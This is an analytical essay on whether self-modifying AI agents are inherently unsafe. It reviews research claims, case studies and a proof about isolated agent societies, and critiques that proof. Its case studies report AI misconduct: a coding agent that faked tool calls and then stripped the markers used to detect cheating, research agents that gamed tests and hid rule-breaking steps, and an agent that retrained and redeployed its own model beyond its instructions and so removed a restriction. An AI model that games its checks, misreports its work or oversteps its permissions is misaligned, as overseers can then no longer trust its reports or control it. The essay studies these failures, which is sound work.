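# Self-evolving AI systems: is a system that changes itself inherently unsafe?

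## What is claimed about self-evolving AI systems

A self-evolving AI system keeps changing after its developers release it. It keeps notes on its past work, writes itself new tools, rewrites its own instructions or retrains its own model, without a person approving each change. Most products that run on a large language model (a program that has learned from huge amounts of text how to continue a text) use a model that stays the same until the developers release another. Researchers build self-evolving systems because a fixed system cannot learn from its work, but they disagree about whether changing itself makes a system unsafe.

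Shao and colleagues use the term "misevolution" for self-evolution that leads to unintended harmful behaviour. Suppose a customer-service agent stores its past conversations with the rating each customer gave, and consults these records before it replies. Conversations that end in a refund tend to get good ratings, so the agent starts offering refunds to people who only asked where their parcel was. This happens even though nobody attacked the agent or told it to give money away, and every rating was honest. Shao and colleagues ran an experiment of this kind in 2025.

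Most of the dispute over self-evolving systems is about whether to blame unsafe behavior on the self-modification itself or on the people who decide how it works. For example, a developer might use star ratings to determine which work an agent stores in memory as good.

### Agents, frozen systems and the update loop

In this field, an agent is a language model running in a loop. It reads something, such as a customer's message or a web page, picks an action, sees the result and continues. It acts through tools, which are software the model can call, for instance to issue a payment. *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (Gao, Geng and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent system as a set of nodes, each with a model, its stored text and its tools, plus an architecture that fixes how work passes between them. Several agents working together under such an architecture form a multi-agent system, and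 self-evolution can change how the group is arranged as well as any one agent.

Write the system at step $t$ as

$$S_t = (M_t, K_t, T_t, W_t)$$

where $M$ is the model, $K$ the memory, $T$ the tools and $W$ the workflow, meaning the standing instructions and the order in which the system does things. Then one round of self-evolution is

$$S_{t+1} = f(S_t, \tau_t, r_t).$$

The trajectory $\tau_t$ is the record of what the system saw and did. The feedback $r_t$ is the response it received, such as a score, a written criticism, or the success or failure of a task. The function $f$ is the update rule, which turns the trajectory and feedback into a lasting change. In the refund case, the trajectory is a conversation, the feedback is a star rating, and the update rule writes both into memory without checking whether the customer was owed the money.

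*Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) divides $f$ into three steps: the system proposes candidate changes, selects one or none of them, and commits the selected change. Selection uses an estimate of how useful a change is and a condition that determines whether it is allowed. The refund agent has only the estimate. If it also had a condition, such as "keep a refund as an example only if company policy permitted it", it would end up with a different memory after serving the same customers.

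A frozen system is the same system with all lasting changes switched off, so that $S_t = S_0$ however long it runs. It can still adjust within a conversation, but it keeps nothing afterwards. Any claim about what self-evolution does needs this baseline to show whether the changes caused a failure or it was there from the start, since some models would hand out refunds before any changes.

Where self-evolution begins is less settled than the formula suggests. Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems*, set three conditions: some signal of success steers the changes, the changes outlast the session, and the agent decides when and what to change without human approval at each step. The refund agent is borderline for them. It qualifies if ratings decide which conversations it keeps or copies, but an agent that merely piles up every conversation does not. Jiang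 (2026), in *A Cross-Scenario Survey and Analysis of Self-Evolving Multimodal Agents*, is much stricter. Once the loop is running, people may add no labels, verdicts, approvals or actions of their own, and the agent itself must do at least one of three jobs: choose its goals, produce its feedback or write its updates. That rules the refund agent out altogether, since a customer's rating is a human verdict. (Jiang uses "fixed loop" for a learning loop in which the agent does none of those jobs. Such a loop still learns, so it is not a frozen system.)

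Gao and colleagues, by contrast, include partly autonomous systems and call full autonomy "an aspirational goal rather than the current norm". The most useful definition for judging existing systems is close to Lin's. Under this definition, a self-evolving system makes lasting changes to its own weights (the numbers inside the model that training sets), memory, tools or workflow based on its own experience, without a person approving each change. A system still qualifies if customers rate it, as long as nobody reviews the changes it makes to itself.

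Lin and colleagues point out that parts of $f$ can lie inside $S$, and this overlap explains much of the worry. An agent that can rewrite its own code may be able to rewrite the code that proposes and selects changes. If that code includes a safety check, the system can then optimise the check as well.

### Four claims

"Self-evolving AI is inherently unsafe" can mean at least three different things, and there is a fourth claim that people make in reply.

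1. The impossibility claim: no self-evolving system of a stated kind can keep its safety.
2. The tendency claim: self-evolving systems usually lose safety unless somebody does something to prevent it.
3. The distinctiveness claim: self-change causes failures that the frozen version of the same system does not have.
4. The merely-dynamic claim: change makes safety harder to verify but is not itself the hazard. The risk depends on the update rule, the feedback and the checks.

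A single system of the stated kind that demonstrably stays safe would refute the impossibility claim. Test runs do little to confirm or refute it, because a thousand systems that became unsafe do not show that a safe one cannot exist, and a system that stays safe for a thousand updates does not contradict a theorem about what happens eventually. The claim therefore has to be judged by its proof and by the kind of system the proof covers. For example, the proof that Wang and colleagues published in February 2026 concerns societies of agents in isolation, meaning that no new information about human safety standards enters the update loop. To apply it to a particular product, a critic has to show that the product is isolated in that sense.

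The tendency claim is about how often self-evolving systems become less safe, so a single counterexample doesn't refute it. Refuting it would require running a fair sample of the self-evolving systems that people build for a long time, without special precautions, and finding that most stay about as safe as they began. This is hard to do well because it isn't obvious what population to sample from. It is also unclear what counts as "without special precautions" when these systems usually start from a model that its developer has already trained to refuse harmful requests.

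Distinctiveness is the easiest of the four claims to test, by running the system and a frozen copy of it on the same tasks and counting the failures of each. If the copy fails as often and in the same ways, the claim is false for that system. The claim is true of the system on those tasks if the evolving version fails more often than the copy, by more than chance would explain. This result doesn't show how common such failures are in ordinary use, or whether a simple check would have stopped them.

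The merely-dynamic claim would be refuted if safety kept eroding under an update rule, feedback and checks that its defenders had accepted as good beforehand. They need to accept these beforehand because otherwise they could answer every failure by saying that the checks must have been poor, and no evidence could count against the claim.

Most of these claims can be true together. Distinctiveness and the merely-dynamic claim are both true of the refund agent, because it fails where a frozen copy would not, and the fault lies in using ratings to select its lessons. The tendency claim is also compatible with the merely-dynamic claim if the update rules in common use are bad. The merely-dynamic claim directly conflicts only with an impossibility claim broad enough to cover every update rule, every source of feedback and every check.

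### Who holds what

Lin and colleagues argue that alignment erosion, the gradual loss of trained-in safety behaviour through repeated self-training, is "a structural consequence of unconstrained self-evolution". They cite three findings from other researchers in support. Safety training reduces a model's reasoning performance somewhat, so selecting for performance creates pressure to remove it. Safety training is also shallow and easy to disturb, because it teaches patterns of refusal but leaves the underlying capabilities in place. Finally, merging safe models can produce an unsafe one. They add that erosion may go undetected, because every version can pass its own check while the series as a whole gradually becomes unsafe.

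This mechanism is plausible, but the argument falls well short of a proof. The three findings come from researchers aligning or merging models, not from systems that repeatedly update themselves, though Lin and colleagues cite experiments on self-evolving agents elsewhere. Their wording also gets stronger as the argument goes on. They first say that the long-term trajectory "may" cross safety boundaries, then that erosion is structural and not an accident of implementation, and then that unconstrained evolution "systematically strips away alignment". That last statement is the tendency claim, but a reader who overlooks the word "unconstrained" will take it for the impossibility claim, without any new evidence to support the change.

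Two other findings in the same survey could be misread in the same way. The survey divides the attack surface of a self-evolving agent into 25 combinations of component and stage of the update cycle, and rates 17 of them critical, meaning that no effective defence exists. This rating describes the state of research in 2026 and does not show that a defence is impossible. The survey also includes a case study of Hermes, an open-source framework with built-in self-evolution, in which all 40 attack payloads persisted through the agent's own updates. This is decent evidence that self-evolving systems have a distinctive risk, since a frozen system keeps nothing from one session to the next and so cannot carry a payload forward in this way. But the case study covers only deliberate attacks, so it is not evidence about whether an agent would become unsafe if it dealt only with honest customers.

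People with a more hopeful conclusion also shift between different claims. Das, Viswanathan and colleagues (2026), in *SEABench*, a set of test tasks for comparing evolving agents with non-evolving ones, write that self-evolution "need not trade safety for capability", but that current agents often fail to manage this. They first deny impossibility, then make a claim about tendency. Their tests can't support the second claim, because they searched for task sequences on which the evolved agent would fail and its non-evolving twin would not. They concede that what they found is not necessarily representative, and their results are instead evidence for distinctiveness.

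Jiang considers the question open for a narrower class of systems, those that run in loops where no human input reaches the goals, feedback, updates or actions. If such a loop can preserve a safety property from cycle to cycle, autonomy and safety need not trade off. If it can't, the trade-off follows from the definition of autonomy, and engineers can't remove it without giving up autonomy. In the evidence Jiang reviews, safety eroded along every path researchers have examined, whether the change was to the model, memory, tools or workflow. For example, the rate of unsafe completions by SEAgent, an agent that operates a computer through its screen, rose from 39.5% to 55.3% on the RiOSWorld test. The starting rate matters as much as the rise, because it means the agent was already acting unsafely about two times in five.

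Jiang's "no human input" is a different condition from isolation, because an agent can receive human input constantly and still learn nothing new about people's safety standards. The refund agent is an example. People rate it every day, so it falls outside Jiang's question, but a star rating reflects how pleased the customer was and gives almost no information about whether the refund was proper.

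Gong, Bi and colleagues (2026) come closest to stating the claim that a system that changes itself is merely dynamic, and not inherently unsafe. In *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI*, they write that "persistent change is not necessarily unsafe". They imagine two coding agents that find the same trick for getting around a permission. One produces an unsafe answer and keeps nothing. The other stores the trick as a reusable skill, gets a high score for the task and uses the skill again, and a model later trained on that work may inherit the shortcut. The agents made the same initial mistake, but the second one's persisted because an evaluator rewarded finishing the task and ignored the permission. Gong and colleagues think a security check when the system selects what to keep can prevent such shortcuts from being retained. The example is hypothetical, so it shows where a check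 would go but not whether it would keep working over time.

Chen and colleagues reach a similar conclusion. They say drift can happen when selection leaves out relevant constraints, and add that this is "not a claim that utility and safety are necessarily opposed". Ruixiao Lin and Shouling Ji co-wrote both this survey and the bleaker one by Lin and colleagues, which suggests that the two camps differ partly in phrasing. The remaining substantive disagreement is about how bad the usual update rules are and how much work it takes to fix them.

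### What counts as safe

Every one of the four claims contains the word "safety", and researchers measure it in ways that do not add up to one quantity. Das and colleagues give a formula that makes the problem visible. Let $J(S; Q)$ be the share of tasks, drawn from some collection $Q$, on which system $S$ behaves within the safety constraint attached to the task. Safety has declined after $K$ updates when

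$$J(S_K; Q) < J(S_0; Q).$$

Somebody has to choose the tasks and the constraints before this means anything, and a different choice can reverse the sign.

The most common measure is the refusal rate, the share of harmful requests that a system declines. A related measure is the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests or attacks that obtain the harmful result. Other researchers count unsafe actions, such as deleting files without asking. Still others check truthfulness (whether the system asserts things it has no evidence for) or privacy (whether it passes on information the recipient didn't need).

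The refund agent still declines to help with crimes, so its refusal rate has not changed. It need not lie or leak anyone's address either. Only a test that tracks what it does with company money on innocent requests would reveal the problem. By contrast, an agent that starts refusing nearly everything improves its refusal rate while becoming useless.

Different measures can also give conflicting results within a single episode. Chen and colleagues describe work on personal assistants in which true memories that are appropriate to keep still weaken the safety boundary by making a harmful request look legitimate. Suppose an assistant has correctly noted that its user is a nurse, and someone at the same keyboard then asks about lethal doses. The memory would pass a truthfulness test, but it could lower the refusal rate.

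A model can get worse at its tasks without becoming unsafe. Gong and colleagues warn against counting it as a safety failure when a model forgets old skills or its output degrades after training on its own text.

An attack success rate records only whether the bad result happened during the test. Chen and colleagues observe that it cannot show whether someone fixed the cause or only stopped the event. If a payment filter blocks one improper refund, the system passes the test, but the memory that prompted the refund is still there when the next customer arrives.

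## What can change in a system, and who or what changes it

To trace an improper refund to its cause, somebody has to know that the agent writes to its memory and that nobody reads what it writes. Anyone judging a self-evolving system therefore needs an inventory first:

1. Which parts can the system write to?
2. Who or what proposes a change?
3. What feedback selects it?
4. Who approves it?
5. Can anyone undo it?
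6. Can the system change its own update rule?

The refund agent proposes changes only to its own memory. Star ratings determine which changes are kept, and nobody approves them. The company can delete a stored conversation if it works out which one caused the damage. The update rule stays as the developers wrote it. Most real systems take longer to describe, and what can change in them, or who changes it, is sometimes surprising.

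### An assistant that edits its own files

OpenClaw is an open-source assistant that people run on their own computers. Much of its behaviour comes from a folder of text files, which the project describes in its guide *Agent workspace*. AGENTS.md holds operating instructions, and SOUL.md holds the assistant's persona, tone and boundaries. The assistant loads both at the start of every session. MEMORY.md holds long-term facts and decisions, and a skills folder holds procedures for particular jobs.

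Of these files, skills can do the most damage, so an owner who reads the assistant's notes but not its skills misses the greatest risk. Instructions and memories only influence the model, which may still decline to act on them. But a skill can include a script, and *Your Agent, Their Asset* (2026) points out that such scripts run directly on the computer without the model inspecting them. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) adds that skills can bring in other people's programs.

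Both the owner and the assistant propose changes. *OpenClaw AI Agents*, by the academic group Bau Lab, describes agents that install tools they need, fix bugs they run into and write down what they learn. With no equivalent of the star rating, the model mostly judges for itself what is worth keeping. The workspace guide limits file size but describes no check on the content of new instructions.

Whether a change needs approval depends on how the owner has configured the system. Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2025) note in *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents* that some "Self-Evolve" skills let an agent modify its configuration, prompts and memory without asking. They also relay a report of an OpenClaw agent that scheduled a nightly job for itself, which added new behavioural instructions to SOUL.md. Nobody noticed the change in its behaviour for two weeks. This is a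 second-hand account of one agent, so it doesn't show how often such things happen.

A change can be undone if somebody has saved the earlier version. The guide recommends but does not require git, a program that records successive versions of files, and the owner's instructions determine when git saves a version. Configuration, credentials and session records are stored outside the folder, so restoring the folder does not restore them.

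An assistant like this can change part of its own update rule, $f$, by editing text, without rewriting any learning algorithm. AGENTS.md includes instructions on how to use memory, and if the agent edits them, it changes which experiences it will keep in future.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a theoretical program, the Gödel machine, that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite will help. Nobody can produce such proofs for most changes to a real AI system. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced the proof with a test. Their system (the DGM) starts with one coding agent, which consists of a language model, a tool for running commands and a tool for editing files. It then repeats four steps:

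1. It picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents. It favours agents with high scores and few working offspring, but every agent in the archive has some chance.
2. The parent reads the logs of its own test attempts, proposes one new feature and writes it into its code, which creates a new agent.
3. The new agent attempts ten coding tasks, and then more if it does well.
4. If the new agent runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive. Otherwise the system discards it.

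After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0% of a sample of tasks from SWE-bench, which tests whether an agent can fix problems in real software, up from 20.0% at the start. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The gains on SWE-bench carried over to Polyglot, where the agent that evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9% without having seen the exercises before. When Zhang and colleagues swapped in a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the evolved agent solved 59.5% of the SWE-bench tasks, compared with 19.0% for the starting agent.

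The DGM changes its tools and workflow but never the model's weights. The agents propose the changes, and benchmark scores influence which agents produce new ones. No person approves each change, but the researchers monitored the agents' code and ran everything in a sandbox, a sealed-off environment with strict time limits. The archive also records every surviving agent and its ancestors, so restoring an earlier version is much easier than with an OpenClaw folder that has no saved copy.

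Zhang and colleagues found no harmful or malicious behaviour in the agents, but one agent cheated by faking tool calls. When its input got very long, the model sometimes wrote a tool call and an invented result as ordinary text, for example claiming that it had run tests and that they had all passed. The researchers used the DGM to look for agents that didn't do this. The agent's code put special markers in the log whenever it really used a tool, and if the same markers appeared in the model's own text, the scoring program detected a faked call.

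One agent scored 1.67 out of 2 without cheating. Its ancestors had tried fixes such as deleting invented results from the text. Another agent got a perfect 2.0 after only two modifications. It had removed the markers that the scoring program used to detect faked calls, despite instructions to leave them alone.

The researchers hid the scoring program from the agents, and they report that cheating was more frequent when the program was visible. Hiding it didn't prevent cheating in this case because the program relied on logs that the agent's own code produced. So anyone judging a system by what feedback selects its changes should also ask whether the system can write to the evidence that feedback is based on.

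The DGM can change only part of its update rule. An agent that gets better at editing code also gets better at editing itself, but it can't change how the system picks parents, maintains the archive or generates the instruction for each self-modification. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) makes the instruction-generating procedure editable too. The Decoder's *Meta's hyperagents improve at tasks and improve at improving* reports that the original DGM scores close to zero outside programming without manual adjustment, while the new version's score at predicting which papers a conference would accept rose from 0 to 0.710.

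The improved procedures also worked in a field where they had not evolved, the grading of Olympiad mathematics. But the model, the evaluation and, in the main experiments, the choice of parents all stayed fixed. Chen and colleagues' division of the update rule into proposing, selecting and committing is useful here. Hyperagents can rewrite how they propose changes, which is a smaller step than rewriting how the system selects them. (The same researchers report preliminary experiments on improving the choice of parents automatically.)

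Other descendants differ in when they evolve. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes Live-SWE-agent, which rewrites its tools while working on a task. This leaves no natural pause for someone to inspect the new tools before they are used.

### Open-ended search

The DGM combines optimisation for a fixed goal with open-ended search. In optimisation, a program adjusts itself to score higher on a measure that engineers have chosen. In open-ended search, engineers set up conditions in which many different things can emerge, and keep novel results that may become useful later. The DGM's benchmark never changes, but its archive keeps agents that score worse than their parents, which would make little sense if the system were only optimising for a fixed goal. Two such drops in score occur in the ancestry of its best SWE-bench agent.

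*Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman, 2020) argues that open-endedness makes the results harder to control. When engineers optimise a fixed goal, the reward is usually a direct translation of what they want, whereas in open-ended search the reward is more like a guess about what will eventually produce what they want. Biological evolution rewarded only survival and reproduction, and it produced human intelligence. It also produced people who overeat and use contraception, because the agents a search produces have their own desires, which can differ from what the search rewarded.

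However, tighter control can limit discovery. Ecoffet and colleagues compare a society whose scientists study and share whatever they like with one where a central agency decides what scientists work on. Scientists who are free to choose may publish a better way to make biological weapons, while those directed by the agency may discover very little.

Ecoffet and colleagues give mixed evidence on whether people can steer such a process. Breeders turned wolves into friendly dogs and produced tame foxes within 30 generations, but an attempt to increase honey production led to "killer bees". Ecoffet and colleagues offer few confident recommendations and say that the existing evidence often doesn't allow a conclusion. Their claim that there is a tension is much weaker than the impossibility claim.

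Sheth and colleagues, in the version of their position paper for a 2026 machine-learning conference, try to make the problem precise. They call a system open-ended if its products are always novel and learnable to an observer. Let $O_t$ be the observer's knowledge after watching the system until time $t$, and let $L(O_t, A_{t'})$ be the observer's error in predicting a later product $A_{t'}$. Novelty means that some still later product is always harder to predict:

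$$\forall\, t<t' \;\; \exists\, t^*>t' : \;\; \mathbb{E}[L(O_t, A_{t'})] < \mathbb{E}[L(O_t, A_{t^*})].$$

Learnability means that watching for longer reduces the error. If a system meets this definition, nobody at any fixed moment can foresee everything it will produce, so a safety review at time $t$ may not cover what comes later.

But the later products are not necessarily more harmful. A program that composed stranger and stranger chess problems could satisfy the definition without hurting anyone. Sheth and colleagues acknowledge that their formula for failed alignment is "not derivable from novelty and learnability alone", because it needs a separate notion of human values. So the formal part of their argument supports the claim that change makes safety harder to verify, but not that change is itself the hazard.

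They also say that speed, novelty and safety form a trilemma, in which improving any two necessarily makes the third worse. They give examples but no proof. In one, OpenClaw reportedly passed 300,000 users within 60 days, while its public registry grew to more than 5,400 skills and an audit found 512 vulnerabilities there. A trilemma could explain this, but it could be explained equally well by the project growing faster than its security work, in which case it could have spent more on security.

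The argument also applies only loosely to most current products. An assistant that keeps notes about its owner, for example, isn't searching for novelty. Sheth and colleagues say that fully open-ended systems are not yet widely used, and they place today's agents somewhere on a continuum towards them.

### A laboratory that uses AI to build AI

The Chinese company MiniMax describes a partial version of a laboratory where AI writes most of the code but people approve each release. According to The Decoder's *Chinese AI model MiniMax M2.7 reportedly helped develop itself*, the company says an internal version of its M2.7 model handled 30 to 50% of a research team's workflow, with people stepping in only for critical decisions. In one experiment, the model independently completed more than 100 rounds of changing code, testing the result and deciding whether to keep the change. MiniMax reports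 a 30% improvement on its internal tests, which outsiders can't easily check.

Whether such a laboratory counts as a self-evolving system depends on what one includes in the system. The released model doesn't count, because people approved it and it doesn't change itself afterwards. The research agent inside the laboratory does, because it updates its own memory and keeps or discards changes without a person approving each one.

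The people who approve a release approve all those changes at once, and they rely partly on work done by AI. Digital Trends' *Anthropic just showed an early version of self-improving AI* describes an experiment in which Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours testing more than 50 ideas for improving the behaviour of an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a stronger model. People chose the problem, supplied the models and computing power, and judged the results. Anthropic also monitored 1,601 automated research runs and found cheating in 39 of them (about 2.4%). Some agents tried to game the tests or hide steps that broke the rules.

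That rate is low, but the runs with the best results matter more because a laboratory adopts their methods. Successful cheating raises a result, so cheats are likely to be more common among these runs than among all runs, unless monitoring catches them first.

A laboratory can usually go back to its previous model, unless it has published the new weights, because it can't recall other people's copies. The update rule is already partly open to change. MiniMax says M2.7 improved its own training process, and that the company wants to move gradually to development, including evaluation, without human involvement. That would remove the human approval that most clearly separates this kind of laboratory from the DGM.

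### Systems that only look frozen

The inventory should cover the parts the system is able to change. An owner filling it in will tend to list the parts that are supposed to change, which can be different. The security laboratory Irregular tested such a case in September 2026.

In Irregular's *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems*, the same model powered an application that translated plain-language requests into a made-up query language and a coding agent that maintained the application. Both loaded the model from the same saved version. At the start, the application scored 0% on the test queries. The researchers told the agent that users were getting wrong answers and asked it to make the application handle their queries correctly. They didn't mention training or replacing the model, but the agent had access to the weights and training tools and could put a new model into service.

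The agent decided that the model was the problem, retrained it and deployed the new version. This went beyond what the agent's instructions had mentioned, because the new version replaced both the model behind the application and the model that would power the agent from then on. Agents were more likely to propose retraining when they had access to weights and training tools, and less likely when there was a clear way to fix the application's code. Capable models proposed retraining even when nothing in the task or the code suggested it, although they were less reliable at completing the replacement.

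An agent also removed a restriction that a model had learned. According to TechRadar's *Irregular AI lab spots agents switching models without humans instruction*, Irregular first trained the model to refuse questions about some fictional competitors, then told the agent that the application was refusing too many questions. The agent retrained the model, and the refusals stopped.

The experiment shows that a routine repair can remove a restriction without anyone separately deciding to drop it, and that every service that shares the model then loses the restriction too. It doesn't show that agents often replace their own models in ordinary use, because the instruction came close to asking the agent to remove the restriction, and the query task suited retraining well, since the model had never seen the language. The restriction was also about company names, not dangerous requests. Irregular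 recommends controlling both whether an agent may modify the model at all and how people evaluate and approve the result.

Switching off the training tools may not be enough to keep a model's weights fixed. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) reports on a model with 27 billion weights that edited some of them directly, with training tools switched off. The best edit raised its accuracy on unseen mathematics problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. The researchers had deliberately given the model access to its weights. Three smaller versions either made no edit or made edits that broke them, and nobody appears to have replicated the work. Still, an owner who wants a frozen system should block write access to the weights as well as switching off training.

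People can also make the opposite mistake and blame self-evolution for a failure that a frozen system could have had. Sheth and colleagues describe an OpenClaw agent that began deleting its user's emails, although the user had told it to ask before acting. The session had grown so long that the software condensed the earlier text and dropped the instruction. Condensing the text made no lasting change to the agent, so a frozen copy could have lost the instruction too. This case is therefore not evidence for the distinctiveness claim.

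## The proof that an isolated, self-evolving AI society must lose its safety

In February 2026, Wang and colleagues argued that a society of AI agents can't combine continuous self-evolution, complete isolation and safety that never declines. They call this the self-evolution trilemma, which is different from the trilemma of speed, novelty and safety that Sheth and colleagues propose. If Wang and colleagues are right, no update rule could keep a continuously self-evolving society safe unless it kept receiving new information about human standards from outside.

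For example, suppose the company with the refund agent lets a group of these agents practise on each other. Some play customers and others play staff, and after each round a program retrains all of them on the transcripts. They never receive messages from real customers, corrections from a manager or a new rulebook. The trilemma implies that these agents must eventually become less safe with the company's money, however good their initial training was.

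### From isolation to lost safety

Wang and colleagues describe a system's behaviour as a probability distribution, where $P_t(z)$ is the probability that the system produces output $z$ at round $t$. They compare it with a reference distribution $\pi^*$, which gives each output the probability it would have if the system followed human safety standards. They measure the gap between the two with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence:

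$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^*\|P_t)=\sum_z \pi^*(z)\log\frac{\pi^*(z)}{P_t(z)}.$$

The divergence is zero when the two distributions match, and it grows as the system gives less probability to outputs that are likely under the reference. Suppose a customer wants a refund sent to a new bank account. Under the reference, agents ask for an order number half the time, send a confirmation code the other half, and never send the refund without checking first. If the real agents give each of these safe replies 40% of the time and send the refund without checking the other 20%, the divergence is $\log(0.5/0.4)\approx 0.22$, using natural logarithms.

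The proof also uses mutual information, which measures how much you learn about one thing by observing another:

$$I(X;Y)=\sum_{x,y}p(x,y)\log\frac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)}.$$

Suppose an outsider thinks it equally likely that the company allows refunds for 14 days or for 30. The mutual information between the policy and the agents is one bit if inspecting the agents would reveal which policy the company has, and zero if the agents would be the same under either policy.

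Let $\Theta_t$ be the state of the agents at round $t$. In an isolated society, human standards can influence the next state only through what the current state already contains. Mathematicians write this as a Markov chain, $\pi^*\to\Theta_t\to\Theta_{t+1}$. A standard theorem called the data processing inequality then gives

$$I(\pi^*;\Theta_{t+1})\le I(\pi^*;\Theta_t).$$

Once isolated agents lose information about human standards, they can't regain it, just as a photocopy of a photocopy can't restore detail that the first copy lost.

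Wang and colleagues then explain how the agents might lose it. In each round the society learns from $N$ outputs, which it samples from its own current behaviour. The probability that a behaviour $A$ appears in none of them is

$$(1-P_t(A))^N\le e^{-N P_t(A)}.$$

Suppose an identity check comes up in one of every thousand practice conversations, and each round has 500 conversations. The probability that a round contains no identity check is $0.999^{500}\approx 0.61$. With 5,000 conversations a round, this falls to about 0.007, but even rarer behaviours would still go missing.

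The argument is about maximum-likelihood training, which adjusts a model to make its training samples as probable as possible. If none of the samples contains an identity check, nothing in the update directly keeps the check going. Wang and colleagues then assume that it decays. More exactly, if neither $A$ nor anything similar to it appears in the samples, they assume that

$$\mathbb{E}[P_{t+1}(A)]\le(1-\eta)P_t(A)+r_N,$$

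where $\eta$ is a fixed number between 0 and 1, and $r_N$ is a remainder.

The main theorem applies this to a safe behaviour that has at least some fixed probability $\delta$ under the reference but that the society rarely produces. A typical round contains few or no examples of it or of similar behaviours, so its probability tends to fall. The lost probability either moves to unsafe outputs or concentrates on a few of the remaining safe ones, and the divergence grows in both cases.

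### Where the proof falls short

Except where a source appears by name, the objections below are original analysis, not published criticism.

Wang and colleagues call the three-way combination "impossible" in their abstract, but the corollary meant to establish this concludes only that isolated self-evolution "typically moves toward the degradation of the safety distribution". The corollary also assumes that training enters a stage where the society's outputs become concentrated and some safe behaviours become very rare. Wang and colleagues don't prove that every isolated society enters such a stage. So even if every step of the proof is correct, it shows that some isolated societies tend to become less safe, not that the combination is impossible.

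The data processing inequality rules out an increase in the society's information about human standards, but it allows that information to stay the same forever, for instance if the society always keeps a copy of its original model. The Darwin Gödel Machine never changes its model's weights, so whatever they contain about human standards stays there however often the agents rewrite their code. Wang and colleagues nevertheless write in their conclusion that information about human standards "inevitably decays".

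Another technical problem is that mutual information is only informative here if $\pi^*$ is a random variable, meaning that human standards could have been one thing or another. In the KL formula, $\pi^*$ is a single fixed distribution, so the mutual information is zero in every round and the inequality reduces to $0\le 0$. Wang and colleagues could fix this by specifying a range of possible standards and how likely each one is. They would then have to show that losing information about the standards makes behaviour less safe, which isn't obvious. Agents that knew the refund policy perfectly and broke it every time would carry as much information about it as agents that always obeyed.

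Apart from the inequality, the argument depends on the sampling step and the assumption that a behaviour decays in rounds where it is missing. That assumption is reasonable for many neural networks, which often lose behaviours they are no longer trained on. But we also need to know what happens in the rounds where the behaviour appears to tell whether it declines overall.

Consider the simplest possible update rule, where the new frequency of each behaviour is its share of the last 500 conversations. If the identity check is missing from a round, its frequency drops to zero and stays there, which is as much decay as anyone could assume. But if it appears once, its frequency becomes 1 in 500, which is double what it was. On average, these changes cancel out exactly:

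$$\mathbb{E}[P_{t+1}(A)\mid P_t(A)]=P_t(A).$$

After one round, 61% of such societies have lost the check, and in the other 39% its average share of conversations has risen to about 0.25%. After 20 rounds, about 95% have lost it, and in the rest it takes up around 2% of conversations.

Wang and colleagues are partly right, because any one society will probably lose the check. But a rare unsafe behaviour that starts at the same frequency has the same 95% chance of dying out. If the resampling continues forever, each society ends up repeating a single output, which *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?* (2024) calls total collapse. The probability that this output is safe equals the share of outputs that were safe at the start. So a society that begins 99% safe has a 99% chance of becoming completely safe, though useless because it only repeats one output, and a 1% chance of becoming completely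 unsafe.

Real update rules usually favour some behaviours over others, and this matters more than chance does. Suppose that 5% of practice conversations contain an identity check, and that the program keeps these 10% less often than others because the agents playing customers react badly to checks. Ignoring chance, their share falls to about 0.6% after 20 rounds. If a fixed rule instead makes the program copy them 10% more often, their share rises to about 26%. Both societies are equally isolated, so the difference comes from the update rule, as the merely-dynamic claim would predict.

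**What the measure counts as a loss.** Even under plain resampling, the KL divergence does tend to rise. This is because the logarithm penalises a fall in the probability of a behaviour more than it rewards an equal rise. But a higher divergence doesn't have to mean less safety. Wang and colleagues' own decomposition shows why. If $q_t$ is the probability that the society behaves safely, and the reference never allows unsafe behaviour, the decomposition reduces to

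$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^*\|P_t)=\log\frac{1}{q_t}+D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^*_S\|P_t^S).$$

Here $\pi^*_S$ and $P_t^S$ are the two distributions restricted to safe outputs. The term $\log(1/q_t)$ measures how often the society is unsafe, while the other term measures only how much the proportions of its safe outputs differ from those of the reference.

The earlier agents, which pay without a check 20% of the time, have a divergence of 0.22. Agents that never pay without a check, but ask for an order number 99% of the time and send a confirmation code 1% of the time, have a divergence of about 1.61. By this measure, the agents that are never unsafe have lost about seven times as much safety as the agents that are unsafe 20% of the time.

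Variety can matter for safety, for instance when the right response depends on the situation and the agents have forgotten all responses but one. But then the measure should count the wrong responses that result. The theorem can hold in full for a society whose agents have only become repetitive.

Safeguards that never change are also a problem for the trilemma. Wang and colleagues define isolation as the absence of fresh corrective signals or outside supervision "beyond the initial state". Suppose the company installs a filter before the first round that deletes every transcript in which an agent pays a new account without checking it first. If nobody ever updates the filter, it brings in no fresh signal, so the society is still isolated. Yet the filter could keep these unsafe payments out of the training data forever.

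Some of the remedies that Wang and colleagues present as ways out of the trilemma require no information that wasn't available at the start. These include a verifier with hard-coded rules and a fixed knowledge base, comparisons with the original model, and rollbacks to an earlier version. Only some of their other suggestions, such as human review and injections of real-world data, end the isolation.

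They could reply that $\Theta_t$ refers only to the agents' parameters. A filter stored elsewhere would then add information about human standards that $\Theta_t$ lacks to the next state, which breaks the Markov chain. But on this reading, the theorem covers only societies that carry nothing except parameters from one round to the next. It wouldn't apply to a society that kept its original rules, its original model or its first training data, all of which are easy to keep.

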